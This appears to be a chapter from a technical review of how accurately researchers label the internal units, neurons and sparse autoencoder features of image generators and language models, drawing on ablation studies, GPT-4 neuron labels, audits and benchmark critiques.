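In the tree and door experiments, the same segmentation model supplied the labels and measured the effects, which weakens the test. Suppose the model classifies ivy as trees. A unit that draws ivy would then be labelled "tree", and when researchers ablated it, the model would detect fewer tree pixels. The measured effect would match the label, but both would be wrong. Strictly, the experiments show that the units control whatever the segmentation model classifies as a tree or a door.

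The segmentation model makes systematic mistakes on unrealistic pictures. When Bau and colleagues dissected an older bedroom generator that produced distorted images, the model's labels led them to match units with "sky", "ground" and "building". They removed these mistaken matches by ignoring the units that were most active on unrealistic pictures. Ablation can also make pictures unrealistic, so the same mistakes could affect the measured results.

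The problem is probably not serious for trees and doors, which are easy to see in the published pictures. The 2018 study also included a test that didn't use the segmentation model. The researchers looked at the ten pictures that most activated each unit and picked out 20 units that seemed to cause visual defects. They then ablated these units while generating pictures that would normally activate them strongly. By a standard measure, the pictures' statistical distance from real photographs fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random ablation. The label "causes defects" is vague, but people supplied it and independent measures confirmed it.

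### Labelled parts of diffusion models

Most current image generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it in one or more steps, usually guided by a text prompt. In these models, researchers have mostly labelled *SAE features*, the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, rather than single units.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, repeated much of the GAN design with separate models for labelling and scoring. For each of 20 objects, a segmentation model outlined the object in pictures generated by SDXL-Turbo. Baker ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on that object than on the others, and kept the smallest set that distinguished the object from its background almost as well as all the features did. Baker then had SDXL-Turbo redraw 1,000 pictures (each object in 50 artistic styles) with the selected features suppressed, and used a separate classifier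 to test whether the objects were recognisable.

| How Baker chose the features and the strength | Target object no longer recognised | Other objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESSI, automatic strength | 67.6% | 99.0% |
| ESSI, strength found by search | 82.7% | 99.5% |
| SAeUron (an older method), found by search | 93.7% | 98.3% |

This is good evidence that labelled features can have the predicted effect in a newer kind of generator, but the test was easier to pass than it appears from the table. All the strengths found by search push the features below zero, which is closer to steering than to ablation. The edit also does nothing where the features are inactive, so the last column mostly shows that they are rarely active on other objects.

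Baker tested insertion with the same features, but measured how much the classifier's score for the added object changed compared with its scores for other objects. A fall in the score counts as much as a rise, so this measure can't show that the object appeared.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) moved SAE features between pairs of pictures during generation, for example from a pig to a rabbit. In eight of nine kinds of edit, SAE features brought the picture closer to the intended result than single neurons did for the same amount of overall change. The exception was deleting objects, which often just moved to another spot. The prompt may still have included the object, and Baker warns that the prompt and later blocks of the network can restore a suppressed concept.

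### The right label at the wrong time

In diffusion models, unlike GANs, features with the same label can have different effects at different steps. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, labelled SAE features in Stable Diffusion with the objects they overlapped. At the first step, the features already roughly predicted the final layout, with an IoU of about 0.26, although the model's estimate of the picture was still an unrecognisable blur. The predictions were much better by the middle of the process.

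Although the late features predicted the layout best, editing them gave the least control over it. Early on, Tinaz and colleagues could move a bee, book or dog to a chosen quarter of the picture by altering features with that label. In the middle steps, such edits mostly caused distortions, and one turned a teacup into a book instead of moving the large book already in the scene. At the end, they changed only small details. This doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the late features, since the researchers note that information can bypass the edited layer through other connections.

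In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) found a similar pattern in FLUX.1, a newer model. Suppressing "cat" features linked to the prompt removed the cat from 26 of 36 pictures when done during the first two of four generation steps, and from none when done during the last two. The people who judged the pictures didn't know which edit had produced them.

Features that seem to fit the same label can also have different effects. Two features in neighboring layers were both active on reflections, in much the same places, and suppressing either one could weaken or remove a reflection. Among the pictures where that happened, the reflecting surface stayed intact in 38 of 44 when the earlier feature was suppressed, but in only 18 of 48 when the later one was. Someone who looked only at where the features were active would have labelled both "reflection" and missed that the later one also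 affected the water or mirror.

Mazur and colleagues also measured what researchers can miss when they choose features by their activity. FLUX.1 often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one, so they suppressed a feature for red together with three others, chosen in different ways. Across eight such prompts with 30 pictures each, the unmodified model produced the requested color 36.2% of the time.

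| How the researchers chose the three extra features | Requested color | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No extra features, only the one for red | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the words of the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most often active together with the feature for red | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Traced as influences on the feature for red | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Tracing influences worked much better than picking the features most active on the prompt. Its lead over picking features that were often active together was too small to be statistically significant, but it destroyed the object less often. One person judged these pictures, and a vision-language model that rejudged them found a smaller difference in how often objects were destroyed.

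The most awkward case for labelling features by when they are active is one that was most active on the word "dog". The researchers' tracing suggested that it mainly lowered the activation of cat features. Reversing it alone never turned a dog into a cat. Suppressing the ordinary dog features removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures but produced a cat in only one. A weaker version of that suppression, combined with reversing this feature, produced a cat in 13. Because the two edits differed in strength, comparing them doesn't perfectly isolate the feature's role, and the researchers found the feature by looking through about 2,000 for interesting cases. But if the researchers are right, "not a cat" is a better description of what the feature does, even though "dog" correctly describes when it is active.

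## How accurate are the labels that language models write for neurons?

Network Dissection picks each label from a fixed list of concepts. Researchers who study language models usually have no such list. They read the sentences that activate a neuron most and write down what those sentences have in common. Since 2023, they have often used another language model to do this. Automating this work has made it possible to label every neuron in a model, but most of the labels still depend on the sentences that activate each neuron most.

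### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the examples that most activate a neuron can be misleading. They ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through BERT, an early language model from Google, to find those that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer. The top questions asked about the meanings of songs. The same neuron's top sentences from Wikipedia, however, began with a date, and those from online novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

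Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, since neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text. Annotators looked for these patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the sets drawn at random.

The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets of sentences that most activated a random direction. A clear pattern in a BERT neuron's top sentences was therefore no evidence that the neuron had any special relation to a concept. In AlexNet, by contrast, randomly mixing the units had removed most of the matches with concepts.

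Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT groups sentences. Similar sentences get similar activations across the whole layer, so whichever sentence activates a neuron most, its close relatives activate it almost as much. The top ten tend to come from one cluster and share a theme, even if the neuron doesn't follow that theme anywhere else. In the same way, the northernmost towns in Italy are largely German-speaking, but latitude isn't a measure of German. A different collection of text has different clusters, so its top ten suggest a different label. (Some patterns were probably imaginary, since one annotator found nearly three times as many per set as another.)

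Some neurons had a consistent relation to particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each collection into five groups by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. For 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, in all four collections as the activation rose, which would almost never happen by chance. But the researchers found these relations by using the full range of activations, and someone reading only the top ten sentences could easily have missed them.

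### GPT-4 labels a whole model

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the method, which works on tokens (words or parts of words):

1. Run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and show GPT-4 the 20 that activate the neuron most, along with the activation on each token. GPT-4 writes a short label.
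2. Give GPT-4 the label and a new text, without the activations, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token. This step is called simulation.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the label's score, and 1 is perfect.

Bills and colleagues also had a score that took the neuron's effects into account. They replaced its real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's output changed:

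score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

If using the predictions changes the output by 0.03 and using the average changes it by 0.04, the score is 0.25. This score takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Most labels scored poorly. The average in one layer was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht. In an announcement with the same title as the paper, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, though most of these neurons weren't very interesting. It also acknowledged that the labels don't describe what a neuron does. A neuron that is active on periods would have the same label whether it helped to capitalise the next word or to count sentences.

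Even these low scores may overstate how accurate the labels are. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalysed 400 of these neurons, for which GPT-4's predictions had an average score of 0.160. Each neuron was scored on a mixture of random texts and texts that strongly activate it, and OpenAI's files list the five strongest first. Chen ignored the labels and predicted 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for every other token. These predictions averaged 0.227 and beat GPT-4's on 287 of the 400 neurons.

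GPT-4 couldn't use this shortcut because it didn't know the order of the texts. But the result means that a predictor can score 0.2 by knowing which texts activate a neuron, without knowing which words do. The labels still contained some information. When Chen had another model make the predictions, its scores averaged 0.197 with the right labels and 0.017 with shuffled ones.

### An audit of the best labels

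Huang and colleagues applied their "all and only" standard to a random 300 of the about 1,700 top-scoring labels, those with scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fitted the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and excluded incorrect or ambiguous ones.

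Even for the best 0.6% of GPT-4's labels, words that fitted the label activated the neuron 64% of the time, a *precision* of 0.64. Of the words that activated the neuron, 50% fitted the label, a *recall* of 0.50. The F1 score, the usual way to combine the two, was 2 × 0.64 × 0.50 / (0.64 + 0.50) = 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels clearly captured something about these neurons.

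The audit counted any activation above zero, which is a strict test for labels based on the strongest examples. Some of the missed words may have activated the neuron only weakly. Other mistakes are harder to excuse:

- A neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" was about as active on words such as "drastic" and "enormous" as on words for small things.
- A neuron labelled "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". The days that failed to activate it were ones that didn't follow "on".
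- A neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 in one sentence but inactive on 2003 in another.

In most cases, though, the unexpected words had nothing to do with the label and formed a coherent concept of their own.

Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to explain how a false label can get a perfect score. The neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "2000 and 2001". The label is scored on ten texts, five that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", where the label is right. The mistake will usually go unnoticed unless one of the random texts contains "2001". If 1% of all texts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

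Even then, the label would probably keep a high score. Suppose the ten texts have 640 tokens, the neuron is equally active on five occurrences of "2000", and GPT-4 wrongly predicts the same activation on one "2001". The correlation is 0.91, and it takes three such mistakes to bring it below 0.8. The error would be easy to see in the audit, because half of the words that fit the label would be "2001", so the precision would be 0.50.

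EleutherAI, a research group, similarly argues that GPT-4, given a broad label, could predict activity on every "stop" and score well even if the neuron is active on "stop" only in certain contexts. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scoring labels on a mixture of top and random inputs fails their sanity checks. Among the 300 labels in the audit, those with higher GPT-4 scores didn't tend to have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). However, the scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a relationship hard to detect.

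### Choosing neurons by their labels

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether the neurons carry the information named in their labels. They picked common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which covered about 80,000 of the labels. For each concept, they chose two tasks that GPT-2 XL could do perfectly on the test prompts. The tasks for numbers were converting miles to kilometres and comparing two years, and one for locations was naming a country's capital.

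Suppose the model completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". The researchers replace the activations of some neurons with those from a run on "The capital of France is". If those neurons encode the country, the answer should change to "Paris". The researchers tested 256 pairs of prompts per task and groups ranging from 1% to 100% of a layer's neurons, chosen at random, by label, or by how selectively the neurons were active on the relevant words.

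Neurons chosen by label mostly did no better than random ones. For numbers, they beat random neurons but still did much worse than neurons chosen by activity. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that were most selectively active had 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The researchers found no single neuron whose activation could change the answer as predicted.

The comparison favors the neurons chosen by activity, because the researchers picked them using the test sentences. Failure on one task also doesn't refute a label. A neuron might carry information about numbers that the model uses for dates but not for miles, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that neurons with the same vague label may do different jobs. But the random neurons weren't picked using the test sentences, and the neurons chosen by label still did no better than them on most tasks. Choosing neurons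 at random would apparently have worked about as well as using the labels to edit what GPT-2 XL does with locations.

The labels may be inaccurate partly because each one describes a single neuron. Huang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict from several neurons whether a word fits a label. With 16 neurons that had similar labels, the F1 score rose to 0.73. But it was 0.69 with 16 random neurons, so most of the information in the similarly labeled group was available almost anywhere in the layer.

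### Is ordinary language too vague?

GPT-4's labels can be vague. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues give the example "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should be active on question marks. Readers can't ask the writer what such a label meant, as they could if a person had written it.

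Huang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to write labels in an existing formal language, such as a programming language, than in a more precise subset of English. Readers would need training to understand the subset, which removes much of the reason for using English.

The main defense of these labels is that they only have to suggest hypotheses. OpenAI says it ultimately wants models to form, test and revise hypotheses as a researcher would, and Huang and colleagues accept that the labels can help people explore ideas. This is a reasonable use, and "related to pizza" is specific enough to give a researcher somewhere to start. But a label this vague is hard to refute. If the neuron is inactive on "mozzarella", a defender can say the label was never meant to include cheese. Even with a database of 307,200 labels, researchers still have to make a vague label more precise before testing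 it.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) has language models write labels in a structured language instead of free English, similar to the patterns programmers use to search text. These labels were as accurate as ordinary English ones, and they were shorter and more consistent across similar units. They also helped people in a user study build accurate ideas of what the units respond to. It seems labels can be more precise without being less accurate, though a precise label can still be false.

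### Labels for what a neuron does

Labels written from activating texts leave out a neuron's effects, an objection that Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also make to labels for SAE features. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, therefore label units by the words they make more or less likely. They have two ways of finding these words:

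- *VocabProj* multiplies the unit's direction by the weights that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. This takes one calculation and no input text.
- *TokenChange* forces the unit to a high activation on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

A language model then writes a label from the resulting list. For example, one unit was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but it made words about war more likely. Together, these facts suggest that the unit helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact would suggest alone.

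Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the labels on inputs and outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted the label and five neutral ones, and the label passed if the fitting sentences activated the unit more on average. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, the pass rate was 86% for labels written from the examples that activated the neuron most, 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. This test is far easier than the one that gave an F1 of 0.56, so the higher figures don't show that these labels are more accurate. A meaningless label would pass about half the time, and "2000 and 2001" would pass easily.

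In the output test, the researchers steered the model with the unit and with two random units, and a language model judged which of the three sets of text matched the label. Labels based on output generally did better on this test, and combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. But for units in MLP layers, the part of a language model that contains the neurons GPT-4 labelled, the judge matched even the best labels to the right text only 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers suggest that these units may be harder to steer because each layer changes the model's activations only gradually. If so, some labels failed because the units were hard to steer rather than because the labels were wrong.

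They also compared the two kinds of label for 100 SAE features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%.

### Several labels for one neuron

The low recall in Huang and colleagues' audit suggests that writing more than one label per neuron could also help. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, no short label can cover them all. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to divide a neuron's activations into separate meanings and refine a label for each. It reports much higher correlations for these labels than for labels written in one attempt.

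Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, divide up the neuron's weights instead. They noticed that when a neuron promotes a single concept, a few tokens usually stand out sharply from the rest of the vocabulary. Their method, ROTATE, rotates the neuron's weight vector to find a nearby direction in which a few tokens stand out as much as possible. It records that direction as one "channel", hides those tokens and searches again, 50 times in all. The search uses no text, so an unrepresentative sample of text can't bias it, although the researchers use some text to label the channels.

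Removing the channel that best matched an input reduced the neuron's activation on that input almost to zero, while removing other channels barely changed it. Some of this contrast is expected, because the researchers chose the channel by how closely it aligned with the input. But the result still suggests that the channels account for different parts of the neuron's behavior.

Avrahamy and colleagues then combined the channel labels into fuller descriptions of 150 neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. A language model read a text that activated the neuron and chose the better of two descriptions. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, the new descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons against descriptions written from the strongest examples and selected by simulation. On the 100 texts that activated a neuron most strongly, the new descriptions nearly tied with descriptions that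 already combined top examples and output words.

This is good evidence that the descriptions cover more of what activates a neuron. But the judge saw only texts that activated it, so a description could win by being broader, just as "animal" did for the pets neuron. A separate test of the individual channels checked for this by comparing the neuron's activation on sentences that fitted a channel's label with its activation on neutral ones. Between 46% and 71% of the channel labels passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33% to 49% for channels taken from sparse autoencoders. ROTATE is a clear improvement, but in three of the four layers tested, at least 40% of its labels still failed, meaning that sentences fitting the label didn't reliably activate the neuron more than neutral ones did.

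## Do sparse autoencoder features deserve their names?

Even GPT-4's best labels for neurons missed about half of the words that activated them. Better labels would help, but single neurons may be the wrong thing to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find directions that each represent one concept. They are now the most widely used way to divide a language model's activations into parts that people can name.

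### More concepts than neurons

Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction.

For example, a layer with only two neurons could represent three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for snow, (−0.5, 0.87) for Texas and (−0.5, −0.87) for the past tense. All three concepts affect the first neuron and two affect the second, so no single name fits either neuron. But the directions can still identify the concepts. On text about snow alone, the layer's activation is (1, 0), and the activations of the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero leaves only snow.

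This works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If the text also mentions Texas, the layer's activation is (0.5, 0.87), and both directions have an activation of 0.5 instead of 1. If the text is in the past tense as well, the three directions cancel out and the layer's activation is (0, 0), as if none of the concepts were present. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for many more directions that barely interfere with each other, and most concepts are absent from any given sentence.

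Polysemantic neurons fit the hypothesis but don't prove it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that even neurons in a network with random weights may respond to several concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers usually train an SAE on the activations of one layer. It has two parts:

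- The *encoder* turns the layer's activation, x, into a longer list, z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), with one number for each SAE feature. W₁ and b₁ are learned numbers, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Almost all of z should be zero, so researchers call it a sparse code.
- The *decoder* tries to rebuild the activation from the code, as x̂ = W₂z + b₂. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant.

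Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises activity in the code, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. TopK SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k highest numbers in the code. In one typical SAE, the layer has 2,304 numbers and the dictionary has 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time.

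In the two-neuron layer, an ideal SAE would turn (1, 0) into the code (1, 0, 0) and back. This calculation doesn't use the word "snow". Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, and researchers hope that the best way to achieve this is to have one feature per concept. They name the features afterwards, usually by having a language model read the texts that activate each one.

There are no known correct names to check these against. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also point out in *DECODE* that a poor score can mean either that the label is bad or that the feature has no coherent meaning. A better label will solve the problem if the activating texts share a topic that the current label leaves out, but not if they have nothing in common.

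Some features are easy to name from their weights alone. Liu and Deng looked for features that promote a tight cluster of related tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", and found that about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models do so. They then removed features of this kind in two models. This changed the score of the feature's top token more than removing a similar feature without a clear cluster did in 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer. The one-quarter figure depends on their thresholds, and the other features may have meanings that don't show up in a list of ten tokens. Still, for the features with clear clusters, a name based on those tokens correctly predicts part of what the feature does.

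### From Texas to California

The most impressive evidence for named features comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This close relative of the SAE learns to reproduce the output of the model's neurons, whereas an ordinary SAE reconstructs the activation it is given. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains how they used the transcoder to build a more interpretable "replacement model" and trace which features influence which others on a given prompt.

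Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The tracing suggested that it both identified the state first and used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", while a more direct route from Dallas to "Austin" ran in parallel.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account on the original model, using labels and groups of features they had already chosen. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They also found a "California" group by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they ran the original prompt with the "Texas" group suppressed and the "California"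 group activated, the model answered "Sacramento".

This experiment is close to an interchange intervention, and it supports the content claim because the labels predicted one specific answer out of many possible ones. It doesn't show exactly what the groups represent. The "California" features might represent something narrower, such as a link to Sacramento, and making the same swap while asking who governs the state would be a good further test. The experiment also tested hand-picked groups rather than single features, and it suppressed features by pushing them below zero, which is stronger than ablation.

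The larger limitation is how the researchers chose their cases. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, that the published examples are successes, and that the short labels are "very rough interpretations". So the names of some groups of features in a large commercial model are justified, but we can't infer much from these cases about a typical feature.

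### How the model adds 36 and 59

In the same study, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 when given the problem 36 + 59. When asked how it got that answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

Judging by its features, the model used a different method. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another worked like a memorised table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. The model's explanation was plausible but unfaithful, probably because the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately.

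The label for the table feature is unusually well supported. The researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could see where the feature was inactive as well as where it was active. It was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one citation, the journal's volume number was 36, and adding it to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as the label implies, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Someone who had read only the citations would probably have labelled the feature "academic references".

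### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody has a list of the concepts Claude uses, so we can't count how many an SAE misses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by making artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with the right number of features and the right sparsity, and checked how many of the original directions each one found.

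In the more realistic version of the test, some planted features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations (100% would be a perfect reconstruction), but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the planted features. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

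The SAEs found only 7% to 9% of the features, but they tended to find the most common ones. Given how the researchers set the frequencies, the most common 7% to 9% of features would account for roughly 50% to 60% of all feature activity, so an SAE that found exactly those would capture much of what happens in a typical activation. However, researchers build dictionaries with tens of thousands of entries largely to find the rare features.

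In a simpler version of the task, where all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the other designs recovered 3 out of 3,200. So the other designs failed at a task that was possible, at least in that version. Real concepts are also correlated, unlike the planted features, though TopK again did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features.

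### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real language models, where they had no list of true features. They compared fully trained SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- In the *frozen decoder* version, each feature's direction is random and never changes. Training adjusts only the rest, including when the feature activates.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
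- In the *frozen encoder* version, the weights that determine when each feature activates are random. Training adjusts the activation threshold and the feature's direction.

If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned the model's features, the handicapped versions should do much worse. In the interpretability test, a language model used each feature's label to predict which texts would activate that feature. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for a fully trained SAE and 87% for a handicapped one (guessing would give 50%). The table shows results for one type of SAE on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well the single most relevant feature detects a concept (guessing gives 0.50). Editing measures whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

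| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

It is an exaggeration to say that the random versions "match" the trained SAEs. Across several models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, but these scores come from different versions, and no single handicapped version matched the trained SAE on everything.

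The soft-frozen directions are also not fully random, because they can learn to point a good part of the way towards a true feature, though they can't match it exactly. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a true feature at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a layer this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But when the researchers raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to 0.31, the scores fell only to 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing, so most of the performance evidently doesn't require well-learned directions.

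These results refute the common inference that an SAE with high scores on such tests has found the model's own concepts. They don't show that the names are false, because all the versions learn from the activations of a trained model, which contain plenty of information about concepts. Even with a frozen decoder, training determines when each feature activates, which is what most labels describe. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs".

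A more demanding test does distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites an experiment on how a model identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. SAEs with frozen decoders were much worse than trained ones at controlling this process through a few features.

### Labels for an untrained network

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, replaced the learned weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the activations. In the larger models, labels for these features scored about as well as labels for features of the trained models. (The gap was wider in the smallest models.)

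The labels given to a random network's features may well be true. Such a network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activation, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on "dog". The label "the word 'dog'" would then predict the feature's activity very well, even though the network has learned nothing about dogs. When the researchers gave each word a new random pattern every time it occurred, the labels' scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

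The two sets of features did differ in ways that the scores did not reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, they were still active on only one or a few words. A feature labeled "sarcasm" is therefore less likely to be one that a random model would also produce than a feature labeled with a single word, even when both have the same score.

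### The feature that missed "short"

Sparsity can also make a feature's name wrong for specific inputs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in a Gemma 2 SAE that appeared to mean "starts with S". The feature was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" correctly. A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the direction for "starts with S". When the researchers removed that part, ablating the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

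They call this *feature absorption*, and it results from the loss function. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" activates both with a strength of 1. An SAE with one feature for each concept needs two active features, with a total activity of 2. An SAE whose "short" feature points halfway between the two directions needs only that feature, with an activity of √2 (about 1.41). Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower loss because its total activity is lower. Training therefore favors a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short".

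The same can happen whenever one concept implies another. In an example from *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, an SAE may learn one feature for pigs and another for mammals except pigs. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

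An accurate label would have to list the exceptions, meaning texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature. Looking only at the texts that activate it won't reveal them. This matters most when someone uses a feature as a detector. A feature named "deception" could activate almost exclusively on deceptive text and still miss one particular kind of lie.

Rewording a text can also switch a feature off. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often features in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 stayed active when a sentence was replaced with a paraphrase. Rare features stayed active 65% of the time in SAEs that allowed 32 active features, but only 50% of the time in those that allowed 128, even though the larger number improved reconstruction. Many rare features only just make it into the top 128, so a small change can push them out. Some of them may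 represent wording rather than meaning, in which case a label that mentions only the meaning would be wrong. A change to the training raised the rate at which they stayed active by about nine percentage points.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the tests in SAEBench. He argues that two of them, which measure how removing selected features affects probes, should not be used at all. At some settings, their scores fell as an SAE received more training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. One of these scores also varied by 23% of its average when Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE with a different random seed.

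The other tests were better but often too noisy for close comparisons. On the probing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Their headline gap was smaller, at 0.03, although they averaged over three training runs. Chanin also compared four very similar SAEs and found that only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven scores measured reconstruction. The most reliable test of how features relate to concepts used 113 datasets, compared with 5 in the older version.

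A noisy test can't show that a new SAE is better than an old one, and a near tie on such a test is weak evidence that trained features are no better than random ones. Some measures even give randomized SAEs higher scores. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted the features in an SAE that had a measurable effect on the model's output. The trained SAE had 328, and replacing its encoder with a random one raised the count to 3,040, because nearly every feature became active.

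Averages also hide differences between features. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to the activations were harder to interpret than the rest and more often near-duplicates of each other. In some SAEs, the ten most frequently active features accounted for over 30% of the total activity on a typical input. An average that counts every feature equally can therefore be high because thousands of rare features are easy to name, even if nobody can name a few important ones.

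### Finding concepts nobody specified

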